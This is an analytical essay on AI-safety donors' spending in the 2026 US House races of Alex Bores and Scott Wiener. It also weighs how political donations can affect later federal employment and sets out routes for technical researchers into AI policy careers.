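Some observers argued that the attacks helped Bores. Leading the Future made him the subject of national news, much of it favourable. When the super PAC entered the race in November 2025, his chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi was 10 percent and Lasher's was 61 percent. The day before the vote, Bores was at 31 percent and Lasher at 68 percent. Part of Bores's gain came from the falling chances of other candidates, but he also gained on Lasher, as his share of their combined chances rose from 14 percent to 31 percent.

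Those odds cannot be used to isolate the effect of the publicity, because Bores also raised money, won supporters and received millions in friendly advertising during those seven months. Favourable coverage in national newspapers also does not necessarily outweigh $8 million of attacks aimed at Manhattan voters. But the attacks clearly helped his side raise money. Larsen gave because of them, and Public First Action's organisers credited anger at such spending for their surge in donations around the primary.

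Opponents argued that the money spent in support of Bores would leave him owing favours to Anthropic, or to the cryptocurrency industry because of Larsen. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies that he would not take his "cues from either of you". Voters who heard that two groups of AI millionaires were fighting over their seat had a reason to prefer someone whom neither group supported, even though Lasher's largest backer was a billionaire from another industry. Bores could do little about this, because a candidate cannot stop a super PAC from advertising for him.

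Bores's supporters are still discussing whether the money hurt him. One reader of Transformer told the campaign's donors and volunteers to feel proud and not lose heart. Another replied that Bores might have had more credibility if he had not been "taking millions from Anthropic". He had not taken millions from the company, whose employees had given his campaign $186,000 by early June, but the comment shows how the money looked to at least one person who follows AI policy. Bores's standing in the polls improved while the money was coming in, which is evidence that it did not badly damage him, though he might have gained more without it.

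The simplest explanation for the result is that Lasher was the favourite from early on. He had worked for both Nadler and Governor Hochul, and both endorsed him. Neyman and Kalshi each had him as the favourite before either side had spent much on advertising. Money may still have mattered, since Bloomberg's $10 million came partly through the same connections, and Lasher might have lost such a close race with less money. But the odds favoured him before the AI money arrived, which is a reason to doubt that it caused the defeat.

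Lasher's victory may also be less of a setback for Bores's donors than they feared. During the campaign, Lasher promised to support a national pause on building data centres, limits on the government's use of AI for mass surveillance, and insurance for workers who lose wages. Bores went much further on catastrophic risk, proposing independent safety tests for the most advanced models and plans for a possible emergency shutdown. His defeat was still a loss for donors who care mainly about extinction risk, but Lasher was not an ally of Leading the Future.

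### Wiener's victory in San Francisco

Wiener's race tests whether a powerful endorsement is enough to beat a legislator known for AI safety. Nancy Pelosi, who had held the seat for almost 40 years, endorsed the city supervisor Connie Chan in May 2026. Wiener finished well ahead of Chan in the June primary, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In race for Pelosi’s seat, her famed political influence was a factor* (2026). Saikat Chakrabarti, who had put almost $10 million of his own money into his campaign, came third and was eliminated, because California's primary sends only the top two candidates to the general election, whatever their party.

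Chan conceded on November 4, the Los Angeles Times reported in *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026). With about 57 percent of the vote counted, Wiener led 55 percent to 44, according to KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*. Chan expected the margin to narrow as officials counted the remaining ballots.

Wiener had a stronger political base than Bores. He had spent years passing laws on housing and transgender rights, and San Francisco's gay community knew him well. Pelosi's endorsement came only a few weeks before the primary, whereas New York's leading Democrats had supported Lasher for much longer. Leading the Future had opposed only Bores by then, so Wiener did not face its attacks in his primary. AI also played a smaller part in his campaign. His victory statement promised to "rein in the threat of artificial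 intelligence", but The Times of Israel's *Scott Wiener claims Pelosi’s San Francisco seat in US midterms* described it as focused on housing, health care and clean energy. Israel had also been a central issue in the race.

Effective altruists had raised money for Wiener through a forum post, *Consider donating to AI safety champion Scott Wiener*. Public First also sent $3 million to a committee supporting him, according to *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, UA.News' summary of TechCrunch's reporting.

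Wiener's election to Congress does not show that donations to him did more good than donations to Bores. Wiener was about eleven points ahead when Chan conceded, while Bores finished four or five points behind, so extra votes came closer to changing the result in New York. The early gifts to Wiener may have helped create his lead, but a single $3,500 gift in September almost certainly did not affect the result. The two results give little reason to reverse Neyman's ranking, which put a gift to Bores ahead of one to Wiener.

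### Whether the donations made AI safety partisan

Bores and Wiener are Democrats, and some effective altruists feared that funding candidates like them would turn AI safety into a Democratic cause. The same worry had come up over Flynn, but it is more serious for AI because a federal law on AI companies needs support from both parties. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump can veto bills until he leaves office in January 2029.

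Donations to Bores and Wiener could change which Democrat went to Congress but not how many Democrats did, because both districts are so Democratic that the contest was between members of the same party. The two biggest AI networks also concentrated on primaries, putting $50.7 million into them and only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general elections, according to an Intercept analysis summarised in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

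A primary donation can still affect how people see the cause. If the best-known champions of AI safety are all Democrats, a Republican legislator may assume it is a Democratic cause. Public First tried to prevent this. The former Democratic congressman Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart lead it, and one of its super PACs, Defending Our Values, supports only Republicans. The network backed Senator Marsha Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee and had opposed an attempt in Congress to block state AI laws. It also backed Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, who has introduced legislation on testing AI systems for nuclear risks.

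These examples show that some Republicans will support particular safeguards. The election results were less encouraging for this strategy. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates whom Public First supported won in November, but several of the Republicans it backed lost. It was a terrible year for Republicans, so the losses are weak evidence of how voters regard Republicans who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of their 48 races, though many of those were for safe seats.

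The November campaign made AI more partisan. Democrats across the country attacked technology companies and data centres. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, described the Democratic victory as a warning to politicians who side with the AI industry. Some Democrats who won promised investigations and subpoenas. Sherrod Brown, whom Fairshake had helped defeat in 2024, won a Senate seat after campaigning on voters' unease about data centres.

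Effective altruists' donations can explain only a small part of this shift. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the elections, and the Trump administration had made rapid AI development part of its programme. Voters were also reacting to local issues such as data centres, which 43 cities voted to restrict. In an NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI will do society more harm than good. With views like these so common, Democrats would probably have campaigned against technology companies even if Bores had received no donations.

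Public opinion gives Republicans a reason to support regulation too. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the Florida governorship, and he then endorsed state AI rules that its funders oppose. Guardrails Alliance, a newer super PAC that wants stricter rules, spent more than $1 million against a sitting Democratic congressman in California and a similar sum against a Republican in Montana, and both candidates lost. It is too early to say whether Republicans in Congress will follow Donalds or the president.

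Neyman had feared that the defeat in New York might scare ambitious legislators away from the issue, but Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, made his record on AI central to his campaign and won a seat in Congress. Leading the Future also lost funding because it beat Bores. OpenAI's employees protested so strongly that Greg Brockman withdrew a planned gift of $25 million, and Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic funder, said in October that he would not give again.

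Small donors have difficulty finding Republicans to support. One forum reader looked into Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota and could not tell whether he was an ally. Rounds had mentioned the danger of AI helping to create biological weapons, but had also called for America to lead in AI for the sake of its soldiers. Bores and Wiener had each written a major AI safety law that donors could read before giving. Few Republicans in Congress have a comparable record, so a donor who insists on supporting both parties must accept weaker evidence about what her Republican candidates would do.

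## Donation records and later jobs in government

Effective altruists who gave to Bores, Wiener and other candidates because of AI gave mostly to Democrats, and anyone can look up their names. This could count against donors who may later want a federal job, since a Republican administration will decide who gets one until January 2029. On the day Bores announced his campaign, Zach Stein-Perlman shared a guide to this problem on the EA Forum, *Considerations around career costs of political donations* (2025). He said he had not written it but knew the author and thought them reasonable. He thought the good done by a large donation strongly outweighs the harm to the donor's career for almost everyone.

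The guide's author, a technical person rather than a policy specialist, wrote mainly for other technical people who have no strong party loyalty and could work for either side. The author worried that if everyone who understands AI safety refused to donate, the politicians who take up the issue would face hostile super PACs alone. But if everyone who understands it donated, few of them could work in government. The author tried to identify the few people who should hold back from donating.

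### Which federal jobs depend on politics

Most federal employees are civil servants. These roughly 2.4 million people do the government's day-to-day work and usually stay when a new president takes over. Agencies are meant to hire them on merit, and it is illegal to reject an applicant for a civil service job because of a political donation.

Only about 4,000 government jobs go to political appointees, who leave with the president who chose them. About 1,300 of them need Senate approval, and another 1,500 hold more junior policy jobs. Very few work on anything related to AI safety. The Presidential Personnel Office, which selects appointees, openly looks for loyalty. According to the guide, the office considers party registration and public statements but gives the most weight to donations.

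A newer category called Schedule Policy/Career covers career employees who influence policy but normally keep their jobs when the presidency changes hands. President Trump created an earlier version, Schedule F, in 2020, and President Biden revoked it in 2021. Trump revived it on his first day back in office, and the government's personnel agency issued the final rule in February 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026).

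The guide puts the number of these jobs at about 50,000, the administration's early estimate of how many it might reclassify. The actual number is much smaller so far. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that made just over 8,000 employees removable at will, according to Bednar's *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (2026). FEDagent's *Federal Workforce Shift Begins as 8,000 Positions Move into Schedule Policy/Career* reports that about 97 percent of the positions are at grade GS-15, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale, or higher. A researcher who joins an agency at a middle grade is therefore unlikely to hold one of these jobs at first, though she could be promoted into one. FindLaw noted that the order also lets agency heads propose adding more positions.

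The guide describes these jobs as lacking the usual protections against partisan screening, but the clear loss for reclassified staff is protection against dismissal. *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that they can no longer appeal a suspension, demotion or firing to the independent Merit Systems Protection Board. A donor in such a job therefore has to worry about what her superiors might find both before and after they hire her. Agencies may dismiss these employees for reasons that include "subversion of presidential directives", according to EPI, a think tank that opposes the rule.

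Trump has argued that the old protections let officials resist an elected president, while opponents say the change undermines a professional workforce, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Order Makes It Easier to Fire Agency Staffers At Will*. Two groups representing whistleblowers and federal employees sued in February 2025. In Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint*, filed in June 2026, they argue that Congress allowed presidents to remove these protections only from political appointees. If they win, the category may lose most of its importance for donors.

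| Type of job | Number | When the president changes | Effect of a gift to Democrats under Trump, according to the guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil service | About 2.4 million | Employees normally stay | About 20% harder to get after gifts of more than $10,000; little effect for technical jobs |
| Schedule Policy/Career | About 8,000 employees moved in June 2026 | Employees normally stay but are easier to fire | No separate estimate |
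| Political appointment | About 4,000 | Appointees leave | Even a tiny gift can matter |

### The guide's advice and its quiz

The author estimates that giving more than $10,000 to Democrats currently makes it about 20 percent harder to become a civil servant, roughly the same handicap as having no security clearance. The author does not define "harder". If it means the chance of getting a job falls by a fifth, an applicant with a 50 percent chance would drop to 40 percent. The author thinks officials do not check donations systematically, but care more about them when filling senior posts.

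A donor cannot easily offset her past donations. The author says that giving to both parties does not make her look neutral. To make up for past gifts to Democrats, she would probably need to have a convincing story about a change of heart, have never switched parties before, and give about five times as much to Republicans, which would be $35,000 after a $7,000 gift to Bores.

The guide tells anyone who plans to give less than $500 a year to politics not to bother. It says that people who are seriously considering a policy career and could work for a Republican administration should usually give nothing, as should students who have not chosen a career. Those who would otherwise give at least $10,000 over two years and do not want a political appointment under a Democrat can still give, but only to Republicans. People who could only ever work with one party should give to that party. Some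 finance jobs also restrict political gifts, so the guide advises anyone who expects to take such a job within two years not to donate.

The guide has everyone else take a quiz. It advises those who score at least 11 points not to donate to Democrats, because they are unusually well suited to working for a Republican administration and would lose the most by doing so. It also urges them to consider joining the Trump administration immediately.

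| Item in the quiz | Points |
|---|---|
| Has a security clearance | +4 |
| Could probably get one | +2 |
| Would work in the Trump administration, for much lower pay | +3 |
| Leads an organisation or is similarly senior | +3 |
| Is excited about Trump's agenda | +2 |
| Is a Republican at heart | +2 |
| Could fit into a Republican culture | +1 |
| Has spent at least two years at a big AI company | +1 |
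| Has given to Democrats as an adult | −1 |
| Gave them at least $1,000 | −1 |
| Gave to them in the last four years | −1 |
| Gave to Clinton, Biden or Harris | −2 |
| Is publicly linked to effective altruism or AI safety | −1 |
| Has worked at an organisation strongly linked to either | −1 |

The full list also includes points for age, citizenship and reliability. For example, an invented researcher gets two points because she could get a clearance, three because she would accept a job under Trump, and one because she works well with people of all political views. She gets one point each for two years at a big AI company, reliability, steady output, being over 30, a doctorate and US citizenship. That makes 12, but she loses two for her public links to AI safety and a past job at a safety organisation. With 10 points, she may donate, but if she decides she could fit into a Republican culture,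 her total rises to 11 and she should not.

The author called the scoring system "kind of silly" because some of the factors should be multiplied, not added. For example, a person who would refuse any job under Trump misses out on only three points, and could still score 11 if she has a clearance and leads an organisation. But the author feared that readers would give up if they had a list of considerations and no way to combine them, and the quiz at least gets them to consider how much each one matters. The guide recommends that people who score 8 or more and like the idea of working in the administration talk to an adviser.

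A past gift lowers the score because the donor has less left to protect. A first gift of $7,000 to Bores would lower someone's score by three points. Public links to AI safety, a job at a safety organisation and that organisation's reputation for gloomy warnings could also lower it by three. The author suspected that a public association with effective altruism or AI safety was a bigger obstacle to government work than party affiliation, and thought this had been true under Biden too.

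The bar is high because the author expects government to need few people. The guide gives an 80 percent chance that government will at some point need between one and five very senior AI specialists for important posts. For less senior roles, the author found it hard to imagine government needing more than 40 people and still being choosy about their donations. The author estimates that 40 is about 5 percent of those qualified, which implies a pool of about 800. If the best-suited 40 hold back, the other 760 or so can donate without leaving government short of candidates.

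Many more people want to keep the option open in case someone offers them an important government job. The author thinks they misunderstand how such offers come about. People who got good government roles had nearly always first built contacts and a reputation in policy, and doing so might take 6 to 12 months. Dean Ball, whom the Trump White House hired to work on AI policy, had already written widely and worked with several conservative or free-market institutions. Someone who avoids donating to keep this option open, but takes none of these steps, will probably never use it.

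Old donations could matter less in an emergency. If the government took over the AI companies or started a huge national project, it might suddenly need hundreds of specialists. The author expects it would overlook their old donations, just as the Manhattan Project employed Robert Oppenheimer despite his ties to communists. Some experts who read the guide were less sure that officials would relax their standards. Neyman thought such a project would make many researchers more likely to seek government work, but that each would have little influence in such a large organisation.

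### Evidence that officials check donations

The author spoke to about seven policy people and showed some of them a draft. More than once, one reviewer called a threshold too high and another called it too low. The author took this as a sign that the guide had combined their views fairly well. But people who know the field evidently disagree, and the average of their opinions may still be wrong.

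The guide includes a story about someone who lost a fairly important political appointment because of a $25 donation to Hillary Clinton years earlier. The author heard this second-hand, along with many similar stories, but none of them involved a civil service job. Such stories are a poor way to estimate how often this happens, because people who got a job despite their donations have no reason to tell anyone, and rejected applicants rarely learn why they were rejected.

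Other people reported wider screening. In a comment on *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, the forum member Dicentra wrote that government employees had confirmed that the administration was illegally checking whether people had supported Democrats. Neyman believed that officials were rejecting applicants for some jobs if they said Biden had won the 2020 election. His best guess was that officials also considered donations for some roles. These accounts make screening plausible, but they don't identify any rejected applicants or indicate how many there were.

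American law on donations and government jobs grew out of patronage. In the 19th century, parties gave government jobs to their supporters and collected money from them in return. Congress passed the Pendleton Act, which introduced hiring on merit, after a man who thought he was owed a diplomatic post assassinated President Garfield. According to *Contributing Bureaucrats* (2016), the Hatch Act of 1939 followed allegations that Democrats had used a public works programme to employ contributors. The law therefore forbids rewarding or punishing civil servants for their donations. But an applicant would find it hard to prove that an official had looked up her donations, because the search takes a minute and need not leave a record in her file.

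Research on federal staff suggests the law worked for a long time. Jörg Spenkuch and his colleagues compared the party affiliation of federal employees over 22 years. According to Kellogg Insight's *Civil Servants Often Work for Administrations They Disagree with Politically*, the number of Republican political appointees rose by 504 percent when Republicans took power, and the number of Democratic appointees rose by 152 percent when Democrats returned. The mix of Democrats and Republicans in the career civil service barely changed. Between 2 and 6 percent of career employees left each year, and departures did not rise at the end of a president's term. The main exception was the Environmental Protection Agency, where departures tripled after Trump's first election, though about as many Republicans as Democrats left.

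These findings support the guide's distinction between appointees and civil servants. They are weak evidence about the present, because the study ended before Trump's second term. The study could also have missed small-scale discrimination. If officials rejected a few dozen applicants for their donations, the party balance of a workforce of two million would not visibly change.

The best-documented recent case of political screening in AI policy involved a candidate's past employer rather than a donation. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced AI models for the government. The department replaced Burns with Chris Fall while Burns was still completing the paperwork to start. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*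 (2026) reports that an official said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. According to MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that officials removed Burns after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Fall, who had served in Trump's first administration, resigned within three months.

The case fits the guide's view that links to AI safety can hurt an applicant more than party affiliation. But Anthropic was in open conflict with the administration at the time, so a former employee of another safety-minded organisation might have had less trouble. The case also shows that someone can avoid political donations for years and still lose a job over something else on her CV. A clean donation record helps only if nothing else rules the applicant out, so each additional reason for rejection makes it less valuable.

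Past political work can also attract attention outside government. After the administration blacklisted Anthropic, Fox News listed employees who had worked for Democratic politicians, including one who had worked on the 2020 Biden campaign. Donation records would make such a list easy to extend. The guide's author knew of no case in which donations had affected someone's ability to run an organisation that did not work directly with government, except among very rich people who had spent millions on elections. But congressional offices and some think tanks sometimes consider an applicant's party. The personnel office may also look at the donations of a candidate's spouse.

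### Neyman's rule

In his October post about Bores, Neyman gave donors a way to calculate whether the career costs of donating outweighed the benefits. The calculation uses *p*, the probability that a person will seek a federal job, and *r*, the value of having her in government as a fraction of the value of having Bores in Congress.

On the benefit side, Neyman estimated that $7,000 given on launch day would raise Bores's chance of winning by 0.07 percentage points. He expected a few similar candidates in later years. Someone willing to fund Bores would presumably fund them too, so he multiplied the benefit by three:

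0.07 × 3 ≈ 0.2 percentage points

On the cost side, he guessed that there was a 50 percent chance that the relevant administration, now or later, would discriminate against donors. If it did, he thought there was a 20 percent chance that the donation would cost a technical researcher the job. A technical researcher's expected loss is then

50% × 20% × *p* × *r* = 10% × *p* × *r*

Donating does more good than harm if this is less than 0.2 percent, the expected gain. Dividing both sides by 10 percent gives

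*p* × *r* < 2%

Neyman assumed a 40 percent chance of rejection for governance researchers, who would apply for policy jobs. This is twice the earlier figure, so it doubles the estimated loss and halves the threshold to 1 percent.

Neyman thought that a typical technical researcher had a 5 to 10 percent chance of wanting a government job, and that having her in government would be worth 1 to 3 percent as much as having Bores in Congress. At the top of both ranges, *p* × *r* is 10% × 3%, or 0.3 percent. Her expected loss from donating is then equivalent to a 0.03 percentage point drop in Bores's chance of election, while her donation raises that chance by 0.2 points, so by these estimates she should donate.

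A governance researcher in Washington might have a 60 percent chance of seeking a federal job. Neyman gave no typical value of *r* for such people, but his comparison of Bores with ten new policy careers implies that each career is worth between 1 and 10 percent of Bores. If *r* is 5 percent, *p* × *r* is 3 percent, three times the threshold, and she should not donate. If *r* is 1 percent, *p* × *r* is 0.6 percent, below the threshold, and she should donate. The answer depends on how much good she would do in government, which she will be tempted to overestimate.

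Neyman also described some typical donors. He thought the head of an important safety team was a borderline case, but that she should probably give if she had donated $1,000 to a Democrat in 2022, because that donation would already have done much of the harm to her career prospects. He thought a junior policy researcher with no past donations should usually not give, unless the researcher would find it hard to work under Trump anyway. By the same reasoning, people who gave $7,000 to Bores can now support later Democrats with little further harm to their careers.

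### How the threshold changes

In *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, where he put the gain from a $3,500 gift at little more than 0.01 percentage points, Neyman reminded readers about the career costs but did not publish a new threshold. Putting his April figure into his October rule gives

0.01 × 3 = 0.03 percentage points

and dividing by 10 percent gives a threshold of about 0.3 percent for technical researchers. The table shows the results of this recalculation. Only the first row contains Neyman's own thresholds.

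| Gift to Bores | Technical researchers | Governance researchers |
|---|---|---|
| $7,000 on launch day, counting later candidates | 2% | 1% |
| $7,000 on launch day, counting Bores alone | 0.7% | 0.35% |
| $3,500 in April 2026, counting later candidates | 0.3% | 0.15% |
| $3,500 in April 2026, counting Bores alone | 0.1% | 0.05% |

The technical researcher with a *p* × *r* of 0.3 percent had a clear reason to give in October. In April she was right at the threshold, and counting only Bores, she should have kept her money. This comparison slightly understates the case for giving in April, because Neyman had also come to think that Bores's election would do more good. That would lower her *r*, the value of another job relative to his election.

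The threefold multiplier is also less suitable in April. It represents gifts to future candidates, some of which could be made early and be as useful as a gift on Bores's launch day. But a new donor could skip Bores in April, keep her record free of donations, and start with the next promising campaign. Her April gift would have raised his chances by only about 0.01 percentage points. Someone sure to donate later anyway would gain little from waiting, unless she hoped to get a government job first.

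Neyman's 50 percent chance of discrimination combines the present administration with future ones, but the risk depends heavily on when a person applies. Suppose the current administration does discriminate and the applicant wants a job before 2029. The 50 percent then becomes 100 percent, and the October threshold for technical researchers falls from 2 to 1 percent. If the applicant would only consider government after 2029, and thinks the next administration has a 25 percent chance of discriminating, the threshold rises to 4 percent.

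Neyman's 20 percent may be too high for technical jobs, even under an administration that discriminates. He meant the chance that someone would lose the job solely because of a donation, after allowing for applicants whom the government would reject anyway. If the guide's estimate means that the chance of being hired falls by a fifth, an applicant with a 50 percent chance would lose only 10 percentage points. The guide's estimate is also for gifts of more than $10,000. Using 10 percent instead of 20 would double the threshold.

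The value of *r* should also allow for replaceability. If officials reject a donor, they hire someone else, and she keeps working on AI safety elsewhere. The loss is only the difference between that outcome and her getting the job. However, Neyman treated the alternative use of the $7,000 as worth roughly nothing, because he thought other donations did far less good. Someone who thinks a donation to her usual charity does half as much good as one to Bores's campaign should halve the threshold.

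A donor could also keep her name private by giving to a 501(c)(4) group. In the comments on *Considerations around career costs of political donations*, one reader argued that such a gift usually helps a candidate less than a fifth as much as a direct one, and noted that most races have no group dedicated to helping a particular candidate. If a suitable group existed and was a fifth as effective, giving directly would make sense only if the gift's benefit minus the career cost was at least a fifth of its full benefit. That would lower Neyman's October threshold only from 2 to 1.6 percent, so secrecy is useful mainly to people who were already close to deciding not to give.

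### Why tiny gifts may be the worst choice

*Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates* reports that, according to several people in AI governance, applicants sometimes accidentally rule themselves out of policy jobs by donating less than $10. Some online donation platforms report even gifts this small. At Neyman's October price of $300 per vote, a $3 gift would win a hundredth of a vote but leave the same kind of public record as a $3,000 gift.

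The advice assumes that much of the career cost comes with the first dollar, while the benefit grows with the size of the gift. Neyman's figures can be used to estimate where the two are equal. He put *p* × *r* at 0.1 to 0.2 percent for a typical technical researcher, and $7,000 is worth giving on launch day if *p* × *r* is below 2 percent. If a small gift did as much damage as a large one, the smallest worthwhile gift at 0.15 percent would be

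$7,000 × 0.15 ÷ 2 = $525

For someone at 0.3 percent it would be $1,050. These results are close to the guide's minimum of $500 a year and to Stein-Perlman's suggestion that people who plan to give Democrats less than $1,000 should consider giving either nothing or more. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the minimums are compatible. If bigger gifts do more damage than small ones, as the guide also says, the true minimums are lower.

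A reader who replied to the post on tiny gifts listed people who have little to lose by donating: those who have already given to the same party, those who have criticised the other party where anyone can find it, and those who could not bear to work for the other party. The reader asked the last group to check whether they would really refuse an amazing opportunity that lasted only a few years. Another reader suggested giving anonymously, but the law caps anonymous cash gifts to a candidate at $50.

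### Are donors too afraid?

Marcus Abramovitch thought effective altruists were "far too paranoid" about these career risks. In a comment on Neyman's post, he argued that people do not look up each other's donations. He added that a donor who did have to explain a gift to Bores could say Bores was one of the few politicians who took the risks of AI seriously. Abramovitch also thought people forgive past disloyalty. Trump made J. D. Vance vice president even though Vance had once called him an idiot and compared him to Hitler.

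Dicentra called the claim that nobody looks at donation records false, and irresponsible as advice to people who might enter government. Background checks are part of the job for some hiring officials, and Dicentra had looked up other people's donations out of curiosity. Nine days later Abramovitch said he might pull back on that claim "by maybe 20% or so". He still thought that people greatly overestimate their chances of moving into government, especially within three years, and that one administration's behaviour did not show that later ones would behave the same way.

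Vance's career is weak evidence of how an ordinary applicant would be treated. He changed his mind in public, won a Senate seat with Trump's endorsement and had years to prove his loyalty. A personnel officer with hundreds of applications doesn't have this kind of information about a machine learning researcher and may reject anyone who has given to Democrats. Abramovitch's point about people's chances of entering government is stronger, because it lowers *p*. Someone who thinks she has a 20 percent chance of seeking a federal job when the true figure is 2 percent overestimates the expected harm to her career tenfold.

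Some people object to weighing donations against career risk at all. If an administration punishes donations and people stop donating, it weakens its opponents without having to reject many applicants. The guide's author compared giving in to such pressure to giving in to blackmail and was very sympathetic to people who choose to ignore the risk, but set the question aside.

The comparison with blackmail fits some cases better than others. A blackmailer threatens people to change their behaviour and may stop if the threats never work. A personnel office that wants loyal staff has a reason to reject Democratic donors even if this deters nobody from donating, so a few hundred AI researchers cannot end the practice by donating anyway. Leading the Future's campaign against Bores was closer to blackmail, since it was meant to warn other legislators. Anyone who donated to Bores because of that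 warning was resisting the super PAC, however the personnel office viewed the donation.

Donors might be able to reduce the risk by acting together. One LessWrong reader suggested that if people worried about AI regularly gave to candidates of both parties, officials might stop reading such gifts as signs of party loyalty. Another replied that this would never be common enough, because most donors care more about their party than about any single issue. The first reader answered that a few hundred names recurring on the same candidates' donor lists would be enough for people in Washington to recognise the group. But the Trump administration reportedly dislikes gifts to Republicans who have opposed the president, and being recognisable as an AI safety donor might not help an applicant there. Until the group has that reputation, Democratic gifts will also hurt its first members' job prospects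 as much as they would any other donor's.

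## Leaving technical work for a policy career

Neyman guessed that a typical technical researcher has a 5 to 10 percent chance of wanting a government job. A researcher who is already thinking of moving to Washington should put her own chance much higher, so she has more reason to avoid political donations. But avoiding them is of little use unless she can get a policy job and is willing to accept its drawbacks.

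### Ways into Washington

A technical researcher with no policy experience can start with a fellowship. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, pays specialists in AI and biotechnology to work in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. It has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and planned to place 35 more in 2026, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate*.

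According to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, every fellow has found a placement, and all alumni went on to policy jobs, public service or graduate programmes. Over 90 percent went on to policy jobs or public service, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal* (2026). These figures cover only people Horizon had already chosen, so they are weak evidence of an applicant's chances.

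Such places can be very hard to get. According to GovAI's *DC Chief of Staff*, the research centre, which Carrick Flynn helped set up, receives nearly 20,000 applications a year and has more than 100 fellowship participants. If all the applications were for fellowships, about one in 200 succeeded. An applicant's chance is probably better than that, because some people apply more than once and GovAI also hires staff.

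The pay figures below come from the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a notice at Rutgers, GovAI, the job advertisement *Policy Advisor / Senior Policy Advisor* and the *Opportunities Board* on the effective altruism website.

| Route | Pay | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon Fellowship, 2026 cohort | $113,000, or $75,000 for junior fellows | 6 to 12 months, plus $15,000 in health support |
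| Horizon Fellowship, range in the Rutgers notice | $78,000 to over $190,000 | 1 to 2 years |
| GovAI post for people starting a project | $80,000 to $180,000 in Washington | 12 months, plus about $150,000 in seed funding |
| Policy adviser at a group that campaigns on extinction risk | $90,000 to $160,000 | In person in Washington |
| Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship in AI safety | $5,000 stipend | For people early or midway in their careers |

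*The US AI policy landscape* argues that a junior job in a congressional office can advance a career more than a job focused on AI, even if it consists largely of answering phones, because the person meets many people and learns how Congress works. Testing models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would be more familiar work for a technical researcher. But *Considerations around career costs of political donations* estimates that influential posts for senior technical people open only about once a year. Most federal jobs also require US citizenship.

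### Building a record before the job exists

Some researchers plan to stay in their current jobs until the government asks for their help. The guide to career costs advises against this because good roles usually go to people who have already spent 6 to 12 months establishing themselves in policy. The author recommends starting now, since contacts and trust grow with time, and says people can start part-time while keeping their jobs. The author makes an exception for very senior people and those who already share the administration's politics and culture.

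The history of sudden legislation supports this advice. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* describes "policy windows", the periods when a crisis or discovery makes a new law possible. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, six weeks after the September 11 attacks. Someone who began building a policy record on the day of the attacks would have been months too late. Other windows take longer to open. Congress restricted cigarette advertising nine years after the Surgeon General linked smoking to lung cancer. A researcher who expects AGI in the early 2030s might therefore prepare for a window that opens too late.

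The evidence for the 6 to 12 months is weaker because the author was generalising from people who got good roles. Anyone who spent a year writing policy papers and received no offer would be missing from that group. A researcher can reduce the risk by testing her fit before she resigns. Horizon's Career Accelerator is part-time and remote, and offers mentoring and grants of up to $100,000. Its second cohort had 45 participants, and it had approved 15 grants by early 2026, according to Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Program Director (Career Accelerator)*.

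She could also ask for meetings. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* describes 50 to 70 conversations one AI safety advocate had with congressional staff in 2023. The advocate found them surprisingly open-minded, but noted that staff are supposed to be kind to visitors and would not tell anyone a meeting had wasted their time. Another person, who had struggled in Washington because of poor social skills, advised newcomers to visit before moving and let people there judge whether they would fit in.

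### What the researcher gives up

The guide warns that joining the Trump administration may mean a pay cut of more than $100,000, less job security and a move to Washington. The size of the cut depends on the job a researcher leaves. A researcher who earns $230,000 and gives $60,000 of it to AI safety groups would lose $117,000 in pay by taking a fellowship at $113,000. If she stopped donating, the groups would lose $60,000 a year and she would have $57,000 less for herself, before tax. A researcher who earns $130,000 at a nonprofit would lose only $17,000 by taking the same fellowship.

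Policy jobs can also end suddenly. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* lists drawbacks including long hours, high turnover and partisan roles that depend on which party holds power. Even the civil service has become less secure. The Trump administration removed hundreds of thousands of civil servants in its first year, according to the *2025-2026 Impact Report* of the Partnership for Public Service, which campaigns for a nonpartisan workforce. If the move fails, the researcher may also find that employers outside politics have little use for what she learned, whereas machine learning skills are easier to sell.

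A political appointment also affects the appointee's family. *Ready to Serve*, the Center for Presidential Transition's checklist for candidates, tells them to expect to disclose financial and employment information about their spouses and dependent children. A spouse's job may create a conflict of interest, and a family may have to live apart for a time.

### The price of an additional policy career

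Published fellowship pay offers a rough check on Neyman's guess that each additional career in AI governance costs $500,000 to $1 million. If *C* is the cost of one fellow and *s* is the share of fellows who have a policy career only because of the fellowship, then

cost of one additional career = *C* ÷ *s*

A year at Horizon's standard 2026 rate costs $113,000 in salary and $15,000 in health support, or $128,000 before training and administration. The table shows what this implies for different values of *s*.

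| Fellows who have a policy career only because of the fellowship | One year of funding | Two years of funding |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.28 million | $2.56 million |
| 15% | $850,000 | $1.7 million |
| 25% | $510,000 | $1.02 million |
| 90% | $140,000 | $280,000 |

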